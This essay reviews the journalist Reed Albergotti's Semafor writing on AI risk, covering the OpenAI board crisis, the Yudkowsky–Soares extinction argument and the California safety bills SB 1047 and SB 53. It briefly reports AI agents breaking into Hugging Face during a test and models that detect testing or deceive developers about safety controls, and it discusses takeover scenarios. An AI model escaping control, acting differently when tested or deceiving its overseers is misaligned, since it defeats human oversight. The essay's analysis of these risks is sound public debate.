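# Reed Albergotti on AI Risk and Regulation

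## Albergotti's column at Semafor and the OpenAI board crisis of 2023

Reed Albergotti is the technology editor of Semafor, an American news site that launched in October 2022. Since 2023 he has written there about claims that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, the rules that California and the federal government have drawn up for AI, and the companies that lobby over those rules. Most of his work there is news, and his opinions appear in passages headed "Reed's view".

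Albergotti worked in investigative and business reporting before he covered AI. He spent 12 years at The Wall Street Journal, covering subjects from sports to white-collar crime, and in 2010 he uncovered emails detailing doping on Lance Armstrong's cycling team, according to Talking Biz News's report on his hiring by Semafor. The story led to *Wheelmen*, a bestseller he wrote with Vanessa O'Connell. He then reported on sexual harassment in venture capital for The Information and on Apple for The Washington Post, according to Semafor's staff biography. RAISE Summit's conference biography, *Reed Albergotti*, lists a George Polk Award, one of the main American prizes for reporting. His newsletter, Semafor Technology, comes out twice a week, and Semafor says more than 30,000 senior tech executives read it, some of whom presumably run companies that would be subject to the laws he writes about.

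### How to tell his opinions from his reporting

Semafor designed its articles to keep fact and opinion apart. Gina Chua, then its executive editor, thought that most news stories mixed the two so closely that readers could not separate them. *What is a Semaform, anyway?* (Chua, 2022) describes a format that starts with a news section, followed by the reporter's view under the reporter's own name. "Room for Disagreement" then gives a counterargument, "The View From" adds a perspective from elsewhere, and "Notable" links to other outlets' work.

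Semafor's section headings make it much easier to tell what Albergotti thinks. "Reed's view" gives his opinion, the news section contains his reporting, and "Room for Disagreement" presents an argument against his view. Quotations express the views of the people quoted. His interviews are also evidence of what he thinks, but he often passes on other people's opinions in them along with his own, and the transcripts have no headings to separate the two.

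The headings are not a perfect guide to what is opinion either. Jon Allsop, reviewing the launch in Columbia Journalism Review's *Semaform and function* (2022), found "view" sections that read like more reporting. He doubted that anyone could fully separate news from analysis, since a reporter already exercises judgment in choosing the story. Opinion also appears outside the sections marked for it. In a newsletter written during the OpenAI crisis, Albergotti says in the background section, above the opinion heading, that tech companies generally neglect corporate governance. A reader who counts only marked passages and interviews will therefore miss some of his views, but will seldom attribute to him a view he does not hold.

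### The terms of the argument

The people Albergotti writes about use "existential risk" to mean a risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. "Doomer" is a common, often dismissive label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause extinction. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible under few restrictions. Some of them call their outlook "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The phrase began to reach the mainstream around the time of the OpenAI crisis, according to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*.

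That name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and skills. The movement became organized in February 2012, when Toby Ord, Will MacAskill and two colleagues launched the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it first became known for evidence-based giving to the world's poor. Its later turn toward AI has drawn criticism, including in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. Donors from the movement funded much of the early work on AI safety, so a fight over effective altruism in 2023 easily became a fight over AI safety.

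A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Open-source AI means models that anyone can download and run, because their weights, the numbers set during training, are public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, complained in February 2023 that it had begun as an open-source nonprofit and become a closed company focused on maximum profit.

### The firing of Sam Altman

Albergotti had looked into that complaint eight months before the crisis. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) traced how a charity came to own a business. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. In early 2018 Musk proposed to take it over, the other founders refused, and he left. His payments stopped after about $100 million, just as training large models was becoming too expensive for a charity to afford. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit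 company that capped investors' returns and was controlled by the nonprofit's board. Sam Altman, who ran the company, took no shares. In the article's "Reed's view" section, Albergotti attributed Musk's anger to ego and power, but also to a "genuine desire" to introduce AI safely.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his post as chairman and quit the same day. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

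The next day, Albergotti (2023) reported in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* that much of Microsoft's money was computing credit, released in stages, which gave Microsoft considerable leverage over what came next. The article was a news story with no opinion section. It also included a memo to staff from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who wrote that the decision had nothing to do with "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and blamed a breakdown in communication.

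Albergotti gave his own opinion of the board in a special edition of the newsletter on November 19. His scoop was that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had left OpenAI's board in March because Altman insisted, and was unhappy about it. Hoffman had cited a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded Inflection AI, which had a rival chatbot. Albergotti (2023), in *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board*, argued that Hoffman should have stayed. He reasoned that Inflection mattered too little to Hoffman's fortune or reputation to tempt him into leaking secrets, and that Hoffman had lived through the management fights that a company like OpenAI was bound to have. Albergotti wrote that a startup can be better off with a board that looks conflicted than with an inexperienced one.

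Albergotti also favored Hoffman because Hoffman believed AI could help people, unlike directors such as Sutskever who worried that it could threaten humanity. He also blamed the governance structure, because the board had shrunk from nine members to six, which let four people remove the head of a company worth more than $80 billion while consulting almost nobody. He thought Altman's lack of equity left him even more exposed. That last point is weaker than it looks, since shares in the for-profit company would not alone have given Altman a vote on the nonprofit board that controlled it.

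### What he told Marketplace

Two days later, Albergotti went further. By then Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman, and hundreds of OpenAI employees were threatening to quit. In *Why OpenAI's board fired CEO Sam Altman* (2023), an interview for the public radio program Marketplace, Lily Jamali asked him what the ouster was really about. He said the disagreement "was really around AI safety" and that Altman had been the driving force in commercializing a technology that many people thought might one day threaten all of humanity.

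Albergotti said the conflict had built up over time. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was controversial inside OpenAI because people were unsure whether it was ready or safe. Its success set off a race with Google, Amazon, Meta and others. On November 6, 2023, eleven days before the firing, OpenAI announced a store where anyone could publish a customized chatbot, which some employees considered almost irresponsible. When Jamali asked whether Altman had paid too much attention to the business and too little to the safety implications, Albergotti replied that this was "definitely the thing that got him ousted."

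Albergotti was kinder to the directors than much of Silicon Valley was that week. He called them "well-meaning people" taking a moral stand, who might be totally wrong but were sincere. He criticized the execution, saying it was obviously not a thought-out plan, and reported a fear among AI safety advocates that the board had made them all look foolish. The "original sin", he said, was a structure that nobody had built for a high-growth startup. He also described the argument for moving fast, that only those at the cutting edge can steer the technology in a safe direction, but he attributed it to Altman and "a lot of people here" and did not present it as his own.

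Albergotti predicted that OpenAI would be finished if the staff followed Altman to Microsoft, and that if they stayed, investors would stop funding the company and it would slowly fizzle out. Barring some unknown factor, he saw "no long-term future" for it. The forecast went wrong later that day, when the board agreed to take Altman back. By May 2026 OpenAI had a valuation of $852 billion, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The prediction assumed that Altman would stay gone, although on November 19 Albergotti had called his return possible, "maybe even likely." He was more accurate about leverage. The threat of a mass exit brought Altman back, and Microsoft's readiness to hire the staff made that threat credible.

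### An article that is only half his

Also on November 21, Semafor published an article on effective altruism and the crisis by Albergotti and his colleague Louise Matsakis. Its news came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the movement's most prominent backers, who told Semafor that the episode exposed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. Tallinn was criticizing a way of governing companies and did not renounce the movement's ideas about doing good. The opinion section is headed "Louise's view", so the argument there is Matsakis's and not Albergotti's, despite the joint byline.

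Albergotti's only comments on effective altruism that day were on the radio, where he told Marketplace that it had become "kind of a bad word" for a big chunk of Silicon Valley. He was describing the mood in the industry and did not say whether he shared it.

### What later came out about the firing

The safety explanation was a natural one. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that Sutskever had told an all-hands meeting the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AI that benefits all of humanity, and that some employees took him to mean the company was moving too fast. But Albergotti had reasons for caution. He told Marketplace that he had not spoken to the directors since the firing, so his account of their motives was second-hand. He had also published Lightcap's denial three days earlier. Lightcap's memo is weak evidence, since he was an executive trying to calm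 his staff, but Marketplace's listeners did not hear about it.

Semafor soon ran a different account from a person familiar with the matter, who said a week after Altman's return that the board had not fired him over the risks of OpenAI's technology or the pace of its advances. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board had hired, reached the same conclusion in March 2024 after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released, the firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner gave a similar account that May. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she disputed the idea that a technical advance had frightened the board and described years of withheld information and, in some cases, outright lies. She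 said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Yet some of the alleged deceptions concerned safety. Toner accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, describes a specific case. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

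More came out in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and Toner testified that the board's decision had no single cause, Newsday reported. McCauley spoke of lies and resistance to oversight, and said the directors increasingly doubted their control over the for-profit company just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, according to Piedmont Exedra. Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. The case ended on procedural grounds, as Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) noted, so it did not settle whose account was right. Shortly before it ended, Semafor wrote in a short item, listed on Albergotti's author page, that everybody had lost and that the case was really about feeding "the angry,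 anti-AI masses". Because the item uses "we", it is weaker evidence of his own opinion than a passage marked as his.

On this evidence, Albergotti's explanation was about half right. Little supports the idea that the directors fired Altman for commercializing a dangerous technology too quickly, which is what a listener would have taken from the interview. The connection with safety was less direct. The directors' job was to keep OpenAI to its mission of safe AI, and they decided they could not do this while relying on a chief executive whose word they doubted, including about safety reviews.

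His written column has held up better. WilmerHale found that the board had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not foreseen that firing him would destabilize the company. Those are the mistakes one would expect from the inexperienced board he described. His remedy is harder to defend. Hoffman might have stopped the vote, but that would have left the complaints about Altman's honesty unresolved. Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson. In The Economist in May 2024, they argued that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", a line Hetzner quoted. If they are right, a more experienced board with closer ties to the industry would not have been enough, and the check has to come from outside the company. California's legislature attempted one that summer with SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

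## His answer to claims that AI could end humanity

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone on Earth. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In September 2025, days before the book came out, Albergotti (2025) reported their case in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* and explained in "Reed's view" why it had not convinced him.

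### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers everything the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to alchemy and say that developers grow a model more than they build it.

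They argue that this kind of training produces goals that only loosely match the ones developers wanted. Companies correct the resulting misbehavior with more training and written instructions, which works while models are fairly weak. The authors expect that as models become more capable, one will be powerful enough to ignore those corrections and pursue an agenda that nobody chose or can predict.

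Soares told Albergotti that "happy, healthy, flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem", so a system pursuing almost any goal hard enough would use the Earth's resources for something else, even without any hatred of people. People could not switch it off, because the world is too computerized and networked. Even a model in a data center with no outside connection could manipulate the staff there into letting it out. The first failure would be fatal, so developers could not learn from it.

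The authors conclude that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge anything like today's. They therefore want every company to stop, including Safe Superintelligence, the startup Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI.

### Whether anything could disprove it

Albergotti wrote that he had read the book with an open mind and that it made him think, but that he was "still not an AI doomer." He accepted a "non-zero chance" that humanity could end this way but called it "far from certain and probably very unlikely." He complained that "there's really no way to disprove it."

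He is right about the ending, because no experiment short of building a superintelligence can show that one would spare us. Some people who fear that outcome agree, including the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. His essay for Time, Irving (2026), is titled *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*.

Researchers can, however, test the earlier steps now. They can check whether developers can predict a model's behavior, whether training removes bad behavior or only hides it, and whether models get around the limits placed on them. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would be much weaker if the results showed that models become easier to understand and control as they grow more capable.

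Some of the evidence since 2025 supports the claim that AI could end humanity. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) quotes her against people who dismiss the danger. The computer scientist Cal Newport drew a milder lesson from the attack, and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the labs carry on as they are. Both readings fit the facts, since the break-in showed that agents can escape their developers' control but not whether they could ever defeat humanity.

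Yudkowsky and Soares answer the complaint in the book by separating easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, though nobody can trace each of its molecules. Similarly, they say they can predict that disaster will come without predicting the route to it. But people have watched ice melt many times and have never seen a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to base their confidence on their theory of how such a system would behave. Albergotti doubts that theory.

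His own position also has a gap. If no evidence could count against the book's thesis, the lack of such evidence cannot make the thesis "very unlikely". He needs another reason for the low odds, and he does not give one in "Reed's view".

Albergotti comes closest to giving a reason in "Room for Disagreement", a section meant for his own critics. He filled it with an anonymous essay attacking Yudkowsky, whose writer claims to be a computational physicist, so readers got a second critic of the book instead of a critic of Albergotti. The writer argues that an AI cannot correct itself to perfection because its process of correction is also flawed. He imagines an AI that reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, and starts out almost 100% sure that the Earth is flat. He says it would invent ever more elaborate conspiracy theories and never learn the truth.

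The example depends on how much certainty "almost" implies. An AI that is 99.9% sure the Earth is flat puts the odds at 999 to 1. If it makes three independent observations, each ten times likelier on a round Earth, the odds fall to about even, and a fourth makes a round Earth the better bet. The AI would keep its error only if it were completely certain or willing to explain away every observation. The physicist's broader point is stronger, that an AI would probably be worst at things it was not made for, such as conquering a planet. This is a fair reason to consider human extinction less likely, though a system could do enormous damage without being perfect.

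### The 5% survey and what a small risk implies

At the end of the article, Albergotti cited a late 2023 survey by the research project AI Impacts. The median estimate among nearly 3,000 AI experts was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction. Albergotti first wrote that 5% of AI researchers believed the technology would lead to extinction, and later corrected the error.

The mistake greatly changed the meaning. If 5% of researchers expected extinction, the rest of the field might be unworried, but a median of 5% means that at least half of those who answered put the chance at 5% or higher. The question also covered a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, so the figure is closer to an estimate of existential risk as a whole than of extinction alone.

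The survey is better evidence of how worried researchers are than of how large the risk is. Knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that forecast accuracy falls quickly as the time horizon grows. This weakens both Irving's estimate of 50% and Albergotti's of "very unlikely."

Even a low estimate of the risk would not settle what governments should do. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. People routinely pay to reduce much smaller dangers. But this arithmetic is not enough on its own, because anyone can attach a small probability to an imagined catastrophe and demand action at any price. A government also needs reasons to believe the estimate and a policy that would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

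### Whether humanity has a choice

Albergotti doubted that such a policy exists. He wrote that "there may not really be a choice, or a clear action plan," because humanity "has never stopped innovating, even in the face of grave risks."

Humanity has never stopped innovating in general, but it has stopped or restricted particular technologies. A 1972 international convention banned biological weapons. Many countries prohibit human cloning, and no one has proved that they cloned a person, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. Albergotti's colleague Capelouto (2026), in *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented*, found parallels with AI in old newspaper debates about nuclear power and its regulation, along with limits to the analogy.

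These cases disprove "never", but they don't show that a halt would work for AI. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons convention and secretly ran a vast program anyway. Few people wanted human cloning, and Germany could get its electricity from other sources. Frontier AI could bring its owners far more money and military power. But training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized chips that only a few companies can make, and inspectors could count them. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, discussed chip tracking, inspections and a possible US-China agreement on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

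According to a hostile review in Reason, the book also calls for an international coalition to destroy rogue data centers by cyberattack, sabotage or airstrike, even at the risk of nuclear war. Readers may well find this reckless. A year after the book came out, Soares again pressed for action, arguing in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that people must heed the warning signs immediately.

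Albergotti's position had shifted by the time he returned to the subject in 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had published *AI 2040: Plan A* that July. It describes a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway self-improvement by AI, delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo argues that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence would bring, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

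Albergotti had previously said that a plan was missing. In a Semafor column on this one, he objected that it reads "a bit like a fairy tale", in which leaders set aside politics, self-interest and greed. This argument is stronger than his 2025 one because it rests on how governments behave rather than on a supposed law of history. The objection might also no longer hold if the deal were better or leaders were more frightened.

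In the same column, Albergotti conceded that even if frontier development stopped today, current AI could drive years of innovation and economic growth, given more data centers. This weakens his argument that humanity has no choice but to continue, because a pause at the frontier would not require it to stop innovating. He also suggested that the safety movement, which had relied on fear, might do better with an optimistic message about prosperity, and he concluded that AI safety and rapid growth "can be the same thing." Kokotajlo told him that the group aimed for careful analysis, not persuasion.

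### The black box problem

Albergotti thought the book did a good job of explaining the black box problem, which he called one of the AI industry's biggest challenges. Frontier models are so large and complex that their developers cannot fully explain why the models behave as they do. He accepted the book's comparison of developing AI to growing something, and added that "we aren't really getting closer to understanding them." Companies hoped to have AI do more of the growing, which would make the problem worse.

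He concluded instead that the black box "may be more of a weakness than a danger," because models were so unpredictable that companies could not use them "for anything very important." He thought they worked best as occasional features on top of ordinary software. He wrote that investors would lose interest unless there was a breakthrough, which might make the black box problem and the risks of AI look very different.

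This is his most original argument about extinction, since it uses one of the book's own premises to dispute its conclusion. He argues that people won't give much power to a model they can't rely on, so its unreliability limits the danger. The argument assumes that companies will wait until models are reliable before giving them important work.

The Hugging Face break-in showed a limit to this reasoning. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, not while doing work a company had entrusted to them, so keeping unreliable models out of important work is not enough to contain them.

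By Albergotti's own later account, companies have not waited for AI to become reliable before adopting it. The summary of his 2026 Semafor column, *Companies have already lost control of workplace AI*, attributes the loss of control to companies giving more weight to AI's usefulness than to its risk. His 2025 argument assumed that companies would avoid adopting tools they could not yet control.

His pessimism about understanding models has held up better. In September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reported that models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, said in the same article that models now detect when they are being tested and reason about it. Developers cannot be sure that such a model will behave as well in use as it does in a test.

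### The column on fear

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after about three years of training models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. His post drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

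Albergotti (2026) responded three days later in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*. According to the column's summary, people who blindly believe advocates' warnings that AI could kill us will miss real risks, such as economic or social destabilization as AI changes how people work and communicate. The title, a play on Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 inaugural address, goes further than the summary, since destabilization is also something to fear. The word "blindly" in the summary leaves room for someone who has examined the warnings and found them persuasive.

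Blind belief was a reasonable worry that week. Lichtenberg pointed to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the claim.

The people behind the warning did more than repeat it, although none of them was responding to Albergotti. Coxon said it was "not a marketing stunt" and told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there vested. Quitting cost him money, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* explained that he fears future systems that can improve themselves, not today's chatbots. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with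 our lives*, he said the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but he did not call it fake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making its goals match what people want (Fortune, 2026). He called the risk from existing models "low" in a BBC report quoted by Arthur (2026). Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, so his admission about the missing plan is hard to dismiss as marketing.

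Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, has worried for years that AI could end humanity. In 2023 he gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, according to Fortune (2023). His timing has changed, and he now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this for Semafor the day before Albergotti's column, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

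These statements show that well-informed people sincerely fear extinction, but not that their fear is justified. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, made this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and considered him a credible witness to what people inside the labs think, but rejected the idea that humanity could be gone by 2030.

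Marcus also shares Albergotti's worry about distraction. He thinks a constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's existing harms worse. Barrett (2026) goes further in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* and treats executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection. In his view, chief executives speak as if they were passive witnesses to an inevitable danger that somebody else should prevent. That criticism also applies to Albergotti's 2025 suggestion that humanity may have no choice, because it would also excuse the companies.

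The public does not seem to worry about one AI risk at the expense of others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. Attention can still be scarce in legislatures, which have limited time, and in newspapers, which have limited front-page space. The experiments measured people's opinions after they read headlines, so they cannot show how lawmakers divide their time.

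The events of 2026 fit that result. Lichtenberg argued that Coxon's warning spread so far partly because voters were already angry about data centers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of respondents were worried about rising electricity rates. Barrett described a meeting in New Jersey where his neighbors asked their congresswoman about both data centers and self-improving machines taking over the world. To support his argument, Albergotti would need to show where fear of extinction had displaced action on jobs or social stability. The most likely place to find that is in the laws legislators chose to write.

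## His views on three California AI safety bills

Fear of extinction influenced California's first major AI safety bill, SB 1047. When an Assembly committee took it up in June 2024, the staff opened their analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that humans could lose control of AI and go extinct. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objected that the bill put hypothetical dangers ahead of proven ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that other bills dealt with those. California now has laws on deepfakes, companion chatbots, privacy and AI at work, so fear of extinction does not seem to have crowded out other concerns there.

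Albergotti has raised different objections in his columns on three California bills. He thinks lawmakers write AI rules that are too vague or soon become outdated, and that these rules may cause unintended harm.

### SB 1047

The bill changed several times in 2024. *SB 1047* (2024), the June staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version covering models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down before training it. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from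 2028, obtain a certificate from an outside auditor. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of a model's development cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

On August 9, in *The brewing storm over California’s AI bill*, Albergotti (2024) credited Wiener, whether or not the bill passed, with having forced many leading voices in AI to say publicly whether AI should be regulated and how.

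Albergotti's main example was Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded partly because they doubted OpenAI's commitment to safety. Anthropic had proposed changes to SB 1047 that put the company in conflict with safety groups that once revered it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic of lobbying to gut the bill. He thought it incongruous to put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe at 10–25% and then argue that companies should face nothing more than fines after one occurs. Albergotti found the clash remarkable because Jaan Tallinn, who provided Anthropic's initial funding, also co-founded Tegmark's institute.

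The dispute was narrower than the column suggested. Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, that legislators adopted some of Anthropic's suggestions and that the company then announced measured support for the bill. Some safety advocates considered the amended bill watered down, partly because it gave the state less power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic and its critics agreed that frontier models needed a law, but disagreed about how early the state should be able to step in.

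Albergotti thought the "real issue" was that the bill was too vague, which let both sides make good arguments. Supporters could say there was no harm in asking the makers of a powerful technology to make sure it was reasonably safe. Critics could say a well-meaning chief technology officer might go to prison for having a different idea of "reasonably safe". Albergotti thought this was unlikely as long as prosecutors and judges were sensible. But he predicted companies spending billions of dollars on training would move their research, or even their offices, out of California rather than take the risk.

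The prison scenario had some basis in the bill's early text. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March version, developers had to decide before training whether they could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, and certify that finding under penalty of perjury. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive also had to sign some yearly compliance certificates. But perjury generally means swearing to something one knows is false, so an honest mistake would rarely qualify. The March version also protected developers who made a good-faith error, if they reported it promptly and stopped operating the model until they complied. Albergotti included Wiener's reply that nobody acting in good faith would face prosecution. Kohler wrote that legislators removed the criminal penalties for perjury before they passed the bill and sent it to Governor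 Gavin Newsom.

Albergotti's description of the shutdown rule was less accurate. He reported that large models would have to "include a kill switch", a phrase that also appeared in the Senate analysis. But by June the rule applied only to training runs and to copies of a model that the developer controlled. The Assembly committee's staff stressed that models people downloaded would not contain a kill switch. A company can turn off its own servers far more easily than it can build a switch into every copy of a model. The rule still worried the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who thought other developers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to turn off.

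The charge of vagueness is fair, but vague standards are common in law. The final bill asked developers to take "reasonable care", and the Senate committee noted that Californians were already liable for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care. Courts can apply such a standard to drivers or doctors because people broadly agree on how a careful driver or doctor acts. There was no such agreement about AI developers, and Lofgren called the science of AI safety underdeveloped. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, saw this flexibility as a strength because it let companies design their own tests instead of following a rigid list.

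Nobody can know whether companies would have left, since the bill never became law. Moving might not have helped them much, because the Assembly committee's summary defined a developer by the model it trained and did not mention where the developer's offices were.

Albergotti's last objection is stronger. He pointed out that the bill covered only models above a certain size and cost, although smaller ones might become powerful and widespread as techniques improved. Starting in 2027, regulators could have updated the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less.

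The March version would have covered such a model, because it also applied to any model likely to perform about as well as the largest ones on common benchmarks. Legislators had dropped that clause by June. Restoring it would have worsened the problem behind Albergotti's other complaint, since it is easier for a company to tell whether it has spent $100 million than whether a court will find its model's performance "similar". He did not say how he would weigh precision against coverage.

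Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a reason that overlapped with Albergotti's point about size. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill set stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend workable rules. Senator Scott Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which relies on disclosure. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from his office, lists the main duties. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed. They must report critical safety incidents, such as a major cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also report a model that deceives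 them during testing about how well its safety controls are working, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law protects employees who reveal critical risks. It creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

In *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (September 10, 2025), Albergotti acknowledged that the bill was a more modest step than SB 1047. He opened by asking which is worse, "the unintended consequences of technology — or the unintended consequences of regulation?" He wrote that AI companies opposed the bill because they saw it as the first step down a slippery slope.

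OpenAI had warned lawmakers that they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act, which Governor Ronald Reagan signed in 1970. Albergotti wrote that CEQA had seemed a simple requirement that development not harm the environment, but that it "hobbled" the state with long legal battles and contributed to its housing shortage. Without predicting that SB 53 would have the same effects, he used the comparison to warn legislators that a simple law against catastrophic risks can look like "an existential risk to those who oppose it", and that the state's biggest source of tax revenue might leave.

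The comparison is weakest on who can sue, which is what made CEQA so costly. Under CEQA, neighbors, unions, environmental groups and sometimes business rivals can ask a court to overturn a public agency's approval of a project. Even a weak case can delay construction for years, so the threat of a lawsuit gives opponents bargaining power. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model, and rivals cannot use the law to delay a release. SB 53 could still prove a nuisance, but not through the kind of legal battles CEQA produced.

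Albergotti's opening question is a good one because it treats inaction as a choice with its own consequences. His column then gives a detailed example of regulation going wrong but none of technology going wrong. A fair comparison would also include how easily people could undo each mistake. Legislators can amend a bad law, though this can take decades, as it did with CEQA, while some of the harms SB 53 covers would be permanent. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely, as Albergotti does, will worry less about that difference. But a major cyberattack is also a reportable incident under SB 53, and the case for reporting one does not depend on how likely extinction is.

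The column's "Room for Disagreement" section summarized Anthropic's case for SB 53. The company argued that the bill would formalize what it and other developers already did, and that without such a law they might have an incentive to put growth ahead of safety and openness. This answers much of the worry about cost, since companies that already write safety protocols would not have to do much more. It also limits what the law can achieve, since it would mostly stop companies from getting worse. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the bill, which would hold its competitors to standards it said it already met.

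Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reported that the law applies to developers whose models exceed a set amount of computing power and requires more detail from those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Companies of that size can afford to publish a safety plan, so the law poses little threat to their existence.

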